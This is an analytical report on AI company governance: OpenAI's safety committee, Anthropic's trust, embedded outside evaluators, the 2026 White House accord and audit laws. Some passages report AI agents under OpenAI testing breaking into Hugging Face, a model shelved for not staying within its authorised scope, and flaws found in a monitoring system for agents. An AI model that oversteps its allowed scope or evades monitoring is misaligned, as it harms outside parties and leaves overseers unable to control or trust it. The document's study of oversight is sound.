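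On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while her case continues. Trump had tried to fire her for cause over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says the administration had not let her argue her case. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026) treats it as a sign that the Federal Reserve may be exempt from the new rule. The Congressional Research Service goes further, saying the Court upheld the governors' protection.

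Other courts are still working out how far *Slaughter* applies. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case about the National Labor Relations Board. The justices gave no reasons, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) concludes that the new rule covers that board too.

The government also claims that the president may fire lower officials and civil servants without cause. The full bench of another federal appeals court agreed to hear two former immigration judges' case on this question, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. In October, Jesse Furman, a trial judge in New York, rejected the government's argument (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

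Some of these disputes depend on which body is the parent. Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, was fired a day after she released a report to Congress on AI and copyright. An appeals court reinstated her, and Judge Florence Pan compared the dismissal to a president firing a judge's law clerk. The administration argues that she belongs to the executive branch. The Supreme Court let her stay for now without deciding who is right, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*.

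*Slaughter* may leave more room to protect members of bodies that only inspect from removal than members of bodies that also decide. The majority accepted that its rule need not cover an agency that exercises no executive power, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board mainly reviews and advises. The decision rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a company from protecting its safety committee in its charter.

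The Congressional Research Service lists other controls that Congress could still use over commissions, such as requiring a quorum, so that a commission with too few members cannot act, or requiring more than a bare majority vote. Such rules can restrain a body that regulates companies by stopping it from acting without broad support. But if a body oversees the executive, a quorum rule can let the president silence it by emptying its seats, as happened to the privacy board. A parent that wants such an overseer to survive dismissals should let any remaining member go on reading files and reporting alone.

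## Safety committees and trusts inside AI companies

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he had his job back and most of the directors were leaving. OpenAI has since given a committee the power to stop its releases, and its rival Anthropic has sold shares to the public while a trust elects most of its board. Like the OpenAI directors in 2023, either body could have the authority to make a decision but be unable to make it last.

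### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's profit-making business, and the nonprofit's directors could hire and fire the chief executive. On 17 November they fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and four days after firing him the board agreed to reinstate him.

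An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. People still often describe it as a fight over safety, and Fortune mentions reports that safety was part of the board's reason. Stokel-Walker considers the details still contested. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous product, though it is better evidence about whether a board can enforce an unpopular decision.

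In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority because they know more than their superiors. OpenAI's employees gained it because the company was worth little without them. The directors could dismiss the chief executive on their own, but they needed hundreds of employees to keep working afterwards. Suppose the directors thought a new chief executive would benefit the nonprofit's mission by 10 units and losing nearly all the staff would harm it by 100. They should then have held firm only if they thought the chance of a mass departure was below 10%. The staff apparently had jobs waiting at Microsoft, so a chance that low would have been hard to believe.

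A mass departure would also have defeated the purpose of the board's power. The same people would have gone on building the same technology at a company the nonprofit didn't control.

The employees had this power only because they acted together. If only 5% of them had threatened to leave, and the harm from losing staff were proportional to the number who left, the board would have risked a loss of at most 5 for a gain of 10. Halting a single release should provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, because employees keep their boss and the product may still be released a few months later. A committee that halts one release after another might eventually provoke a similar revolt.

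The employees also had little evidence to judge the board by. As with over-accountability, they could see an unwelcome decision but not the reasons for it. A committee that may have to make an unpopular decision should therefore work out in advance how much of its evidence it can show the staff.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. It has this power even though it owns 26% of the company, a stake that other shareholders could normally outvote.

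The memorandum also sets out the powers of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt releases that meet the company's own thresholds. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the reorganisation too.

The committee does not normally decide whether a model is safe to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated to act for him, then decides. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead.

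When a safety committee is short of time, it makes a large difference whether models are released unless the committee objects or held until it approves. Suppose management wants to release 20 models a year, and a fully informed committee would stop 5 of them. The committee finishes its review before the release date in 60% of cases. If it only has the power to halt releases, it stops 3 of the 5 and the other 2 go out. If each release needs the committee's signature, none of the 5 go out, but 6 of the 15 sound models have to wait. A parent body that fears irreversible harm more than delay should prefer to require the signature.

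The power to halt also works in only one direction, because the committee can insist on more caution than management wants but can't order a release that management has cancelled. In the delegation model's terms, it can set a floor on caution but not a ceiling.

#### Whether the committee's parent is independent

The committee's parent is the foundation's board, and many of that board's members are also directors of the company. Suppose the foundation had eight directors, six of whom also sat on the company's board and were responsible for its business. If the committee halted an important release, those six could outvote the other two on whether to keep the committee's members.

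Overlapping directors have the advantage of learning a good deal about the company that an outside board might never hear. They are also not bound to put the company first. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors in this position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Even without the overlap, the foundation would have an interest in the company's profits, because it owns 26% of the company. If the company were worth $1 trillion and a halt lowered its value by 2%, the foundation would lose $5.2 billion. It could have spent that money on its charitable work, so even a director with no personal stake would have a respectable reason to resist the halt.

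OpenAI has kept some of the committee's members off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a director of the foundation only. So is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, though he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. An observer can hear what the directors hear without sharing responsibility for the company's profits. This is close to the arrangement that Adams and Ferreira's model favours, in which a strict overseer does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill for information. But an observer learns only what reaches the board, which management largely decides.

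Christiano's views are unusually easy to find. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

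With these views, Christiano may be stricter than the foundation's other directors would be after reading the same files. Like Rogoff's strict central banker, he could still help the foundation by changing what others do beforehand, since engineers know roughly what to expect from his public statement. The benefit disappears if they also expect the foundation's board to overrule or replace him. He is also only one member of the committee, though he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the others took these issues.

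The attorneys general provide some protection against an overlapping board. Both states' laws make them responsible for seeing that charities keep to their purposes, so someone outside OpenAI would have standing to object if the foundation's directors stripped the committee of its powers. But attorneys general depend on information too, and they are unlikely to learn that a committee has stopped asking hard questions.

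OpenAI can argue that a charity now has full control over who runs its business, and that the charity's safety committee has an explicit right to stop a release. Aprill agrees that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the company. She still objects that outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about it.

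### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It presents the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a way to make directors balance that purpose against investors' interests when a decision could affect people far beyond the company.

The trust does this by choosing directors. At first it could elect one of the company's five, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects and can remove four of seven directors. The trust holds this power through a special class of stock, Class T, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company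 filed in October before selling shares to the public. The stock gives the trust no share of the profits and generally no other votes.

#### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people who held seats in late October:

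- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the four trustees made his career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may not need to judge a model's test results themselves if their main task is to choose directors who can. But they have to recognise when those directors have judged badly, and will probably rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to explain the evidence.

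When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Without equity, trustees lack the most obvious reason to put the share price first, but the company can still offer them a job afterwards, which is the favour Tirole thought defence contractors used. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

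Anthropic may simply have seen that Cuéllar was able, and the move is not evidence that he did anything for the company in return. But other trustees now know such a move is possible. Suppose an executive post would be worth $5 million to a trustee, and he thinks staying on good terms with management gives him a one in twenty chance of getting it. That chance would be worth $250,000 to him, although he owns no shares. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would reduce this stake, though it might deter some good candidates.

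#### From electing directors to controlling the company

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it has to act through the directors it elects. Those directors hold four of the seven board seats, so if the other three directors oppose the trust, all four must side with it. If each would independently do so 90% of the time, all four would do so only 66% of the time. The trustees could replace a director who disagreed with them, but finding a new one might take longer than the company needs to release a model.

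One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could normally break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave the casting vote to the executive they were supposed to check, although they kept their right to a majority.

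The directors the trust elects also don't have to be financially disinterested. One of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, has a small holding of Anthropic shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more when the company went public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the fund bought that amount, a 4% fall in the share price would cost it $12 million. Hastings could not take that money back for himself, but he might still care how much the fund can give away.

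Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan and, loops infers, Liddell. So the trustees have at least a formal link to the board members who study safety.

It is much less clear who can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule sending release decisions to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but its powers in the charter are more indirect. Anthropic must tell the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, and loops presumes the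 trust could then use its directors to prevent them.

Advance notice is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose the trustees need three weeks to understand a proposal, and their directors need another two to call a meeting and vote. With four weeks' notice, they could object to the proposal but not vote in time to stop it. The company also writes the notice, so the trustees start from its description of its plans.

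#### The founders' vote

Seven of Anthropic's founders hold a special Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the founders can decide how to vote it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the vote, according to Financial Express, so all seven together have about 61%.

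The special share gives no right to profits, and each founder can keep a say in it after giving away 98% of their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. A founder who did so would have less financial reason to hurry a release, but would keep the same power and lose less if the company did badly.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic defends this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Because the founders can ignore shareholders, the arrangement protects a reckless decision as well as it protects a cautious one, such as resisting pressure for faster releases.

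The founders' share loses its power once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. A buyer of most of the ordinary shares could still elect only three of seven directors as long as the trust kept its special stock. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for now and the trust to do so once enough of them have left. The founders have thus kept outsiders from taking control while they are at the company and arranged for the trust to do so afterward.

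#### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic's original plan apparently let a large majority of stockholders change or abolish the trust. According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 had no provision for overriding the trust, and the trust's special stock could be turned into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained some way to dissolve the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree.

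The filing also creates Class E stock, which gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has formalized something like the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 when they threatened to leave. Staff and leaders who agreed with each other could overrule the trust by voting instead.

The trust, like the staff in Jo's model, could still keep considerable power if overruling it takes effort. Suppose the founders and employees want four weeks of testing for a new model and the trust wants ten. If they will overrule only a decision more than five weeks from theirs, the trust can get nine. If they will overrule anything more than one week away, it can get only five. The trust's power therefore depends heavily on how large a majority the founders and employees would need to overrule it.

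#### To whom the trustees are loyal

A loyal overseer decides as its informed parent would, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no parent in the ordinary sense. It is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees run it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit named people. Anthropic's purpose is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but people can't collectively review a report or hold a vote on that scale.

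The trustees may be loyal to the founders as they were when they wrote down the purpose. In that case, the founders would have appointed trustees in Majone's sense, to bind themselves. A loyal trustee would sometimes have to resist the same seven founders once they had a company to protect with an expected value of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard. But if the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, the trust binds them only when the employees also oppose their decision.

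In practice, the trustees answer mostly to one another. They serve one-year terms and vote on who fills the seats, according to loops. Three of five could therefore replace the other two within a year. This makes it easy to remove a lazy or dishonest trustee, but it also lets a majority drop a colleague who objects too often. Like any body that chooses its own members, the trust can perpetuate its mistakes. The company also takes part in the consultations, which gives it a further chance to influence who joins.

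Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks it is a mistake to give this kind of security to people charged with protecting a company's mission. His example, in an interview with Fortune, was Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to look after its social mission when Unilever bought it. He thought the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". After a dispute over the brand's politics, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion.

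Fried's objection is strongest when the owners bear all the harm from a bad decision. If an ice-cream company leaves a profitable market, its owners lose money and almost nobody else is harmed. A dangerous AI model could harm people who own no part of the company that made it, so it is less obvious that shareholders should have the last word. But his point about removal still applies, because trustees whom nobody can dismiss might neglect the public as easily as they ignore investors. Delaware law lets stockholders who own enough shares, but not members of the public, sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties.

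Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the initial trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Critics of the trust disagree about whether it has too much power or too little. Kahn reports the complaint that the trust and the founders together leave public shareholders almost no say. Others worry that the trust could not stop the founders. Still others, including loops, worry that outsiders cannot tell whether it could, because Anthropic has not published enough. The trust could be too weak to restrain the founders and still strong enough to keep investors from having much say.

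### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The foundation's board | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Discretion | Can require safety changes or halt a release | Can elect and remove four of seven directors |
| Information | Reviews safety work at the company; Christiano observes its board | Advance notice of certain major steps; otherwise mostly from the company and its directors |
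| Pay and financial interest | The foundation that appoints the members owns 26% of the company | Trustees hold no equity, though directors they elect may |
| Removal | The foundation's board | The other trustees; the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust |

OpenAI's committee is better placed to stop a particular model because it can act directly, without first replacing a director. Anthropic's trust has more influence over who runs the company over several years because it controls most of the board. Neither power easily substitutes for the other. The committee can halt one release after another and still leave reckless managers in place, and a director elected after a model's release cannot recall it.

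Changes in control would also affect the two bodies differently. OpenAI's committee depends on the foundation's board, so a new board majority could weaken it by appointing more lenient members, without changing its formal powers. At Anthropic, a new majority among ordinary shareholders would not affect the trust. The more likely danger is a slow change among the trustees, which no regular election would interrupt.

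Each company could borrow something from the other. The foundation could give committee members fixed terms and allow their removal only for cause, which would protect them from the directors they have to oppose. Anthropic could give its safety and risk committee a written right to halt releases, and require it to tell the trustees whenever management asked it not to use that right. The trustees would then have something definite to judge their directors by.

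The financial safeguards also cover different people. Anthropic does not let its trustees hold equity, but it does let the directors who vote on the company's business hold it. OpenAI keeps the chair of its safety committee off the company's board, but the foundation that appoints him profits when the company does. In both cases, someone directly above or below the overseer in the chain of authority has a financial interest in releasing models.

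### Whether anyone has used these powers

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused parts of their work that summer. It is unclear whether the committee or the trust played any part in these decisions.

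Management might have withdrawn a release on its own, or because it expected the committee to stop it. An overseer with a credible veto may rarely have to use it. Suppose a strong committee leads management to withdraw nine in ten dangerous releases before the committee has to act, while a weak committee never halts anything. If three dangerous releases come up in a year, there is a 73% chance that even the strong committee issues no formal halt. An observer who began with even odds between the two should still give a 42% chance that the committee is strong after a year without a halt.

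A cancelled release is also weak evidence that a safety committee has influence. Executives may cancel a model because they fear a lawsuit, a regulator or an embarrassing failure, and would have done so without a committee. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as a promise to admit embedded outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

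Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by behaviour and results they can verify. For a pause, this would mean publishing the date the committee first saw the evidence, what it asked for and who decided. If management had proposed to release the model and the committee refused, the committee would have shown that it could enforce its decision. If the committee learned of the pause from a press release, its members should ask why nobody told them sooner.

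## Outside evaluators and public oversight bodies for advanced AI

If an AI company's safety committee says it has read the evidence, outsiders still have to trust the company about what that evidence was. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the leading developers agreed at the White House to use outside auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, and some researchers want Congress to employ its own evaluators.

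When a company invites in an evaluator, the evaluator gets its authority from the company it oversees, so that company is also its parent. Legislators, investors and the public rely on the evaluator's reports, but they didn't appoint it and can't dismiss it. How well it serves them depends on the terms it works under.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six of its employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It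 can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

METR seems to have bargained for some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA reports that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic still withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

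Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself and could presumably end the arrangement.

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company states that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it should not need fees from developers. (Its donors could influence it instead, so readers should know who they are.)

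Anthropic will directly pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Suppose Accenture earns $20 million a year from the evaluation and $200 million from the joint business. If a harsh report cost Accenture 15% of its income from the joint business, it would lose $30 million, more than the whole evaluation fee.

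Anthropic can also reward evaluators with better access. It has three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews risks from biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. This is reasonable caution with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in the meantime.

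### What METR could publish

METR tested its new rights in November, when it assessed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR had said beforehand that its report would describe the limits of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes them at the start. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

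Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report, while the November team had much deeper access and therefore more to reveal. Comparing the number of redactions in the two reviews would therefore give the wrong impression of which evaluators had the better terms.

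Readers of the November report still have to trust METR's judgement, because they cannot see most of the evidence behind it. This would matter less if evaluators were measuring something well understood, as pollution inspectors do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. She concludes that the evidence itself should be public. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest evaluator might have read it differently.

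Concern about competitors is a reason for Anthropic to withhold evidence from the public, but not from its own Long-Term Benefit Trust. If METR gave the trustees the unredacted report, they would have an account of the facts that management had not written. The trustees could also choose the evaluator, instead of leaving that choice to the company.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has let outsiders see more since the summer, but its initial terms were strict. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public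 received a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluation at OpenAI | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
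|---|---|---|
| METR, June | The model, its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | What OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve |
| METR and Redwood, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI removed |
| Apollo, four months from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
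| Transluce, six weeks from November | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI acknowledges that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an overseer.

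Mowshowitz approves of the four choices but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the staff's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The engagements are also short. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their current engagement with about eight more weeks in early 2027, and an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be lenient in its first engagement.

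OpenAI replies that it developed its procedures with the evaluators, that the procedures balance access against security, and that nobody has yet set standards for such work. Its concern about security has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Rules about what evaluators may take off-site would address this risk. Security does not seem to require OpenAI to exclude its compliance with its own commitments from all four evaluations.

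### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack, and their August report showed how large the attack had been. METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief", according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

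That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get anyone to remove it.

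OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. It also shared an internal memo saying that the company strongly agrees with the recommendations the three later made and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

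The public statements don't show what information the three shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. OpenAI has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and some of those people may also be its critics. But even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have seen it dismiss the main contact of an outside investigation. Suppose an engineer knows of a failed test and values telling the evaluators at 4 and her job at 100. If she thinks speaking carries a 2% risk of dismissal, she expects to lose 2, so she speaks. She keeps quiet if what she has seen raises her estimate to 5%, because she then expects to lose 5.

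One of Apollo's terms may make this worse. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody said, and if only three people knew it, OpenAI can probably guess who said it. Apollo would protect its sources better by looking for a document that shows the same thing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help most if evaluators routinely interviewed many people.

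The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express. The committee is better placed than the public to find out what happened because it could ask for confidential access to the evidence behind the dismissals.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate, which the White House considers "morally binding". One objection is that nobody can enforce the accord, so a company could break its promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

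The promise is also easy to keep. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, although some last only weeks.

The administration could pressure the companies in other ways, but it may not want to do so in support of cautious auditors. Before the accord, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson revealed that the agency was investigating several signatories. Trump soon appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force", which manages the government's relations with the same companies. In Austin's view, the administration can now endorse the self-regulation it likes and threaten companies that coordinate in ways it doesn't. If an auditor recommends a long delay, the company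 may have to consider the government's displeasure as well as the lost sales.

An auditor's report might still create duties for directors through company law rather than the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts hold that directors can be personally liable if they make no effort to monitor a serious risk or consciously ignore clear warnings about it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. If an auditor tells a board committee in writing that a safeguard has failed, the directors cannot later claim they didn't know.

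This is a weak protection for the public. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not sue them for breaching it. Courts rarely hold directors liable for discussing a warning and deciding in good faith to go ahead. A board that fears written warnings may also prefer an auditor who writes vague ones.

### Audits required by law

A state law can require a company to use an auditor, and that requirement lasts until the legislature or a court ends it. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors.

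A law can also make a missing audit easier to notice. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until an auditor finishes, but the auditor needs another month and waiting would cost the company $200 million. If the company releases the model early, there is a 30% chance that the public finds out, and the scandal would cost $500 million. The expected loss from breaking the promise is $150 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company releases early. If the law requires the auditor to file a report before every release, everyone can see when a report is missing. Releasing early would then cost the company the full $500 million, so it waits, even if the law imposes no fine.

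A state can use a register to help decide who may act as an auditor, and can strike off those who file false reports. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and could strike them off, but many still reported false readings while the factories chose and paid them. Suppose a register lists five evaluators, and each independently has a 20% chance of accepting a doubtful safety case. A developer that can privately ask all five has a 67% chance of finding one that will accept it. If the state assigns an evaluator at random, the chance of acceptance is 20%.

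Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and a developer will not want to open its systems to a team it has never vetted. The state could let each developer reject a limited number of evaluators for security reasons before the draw.

### A standards body created by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up and fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

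Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order to create one. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

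SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. The companies it sets standards for would also be its creators, so it could be loyal to them and still fail the public.

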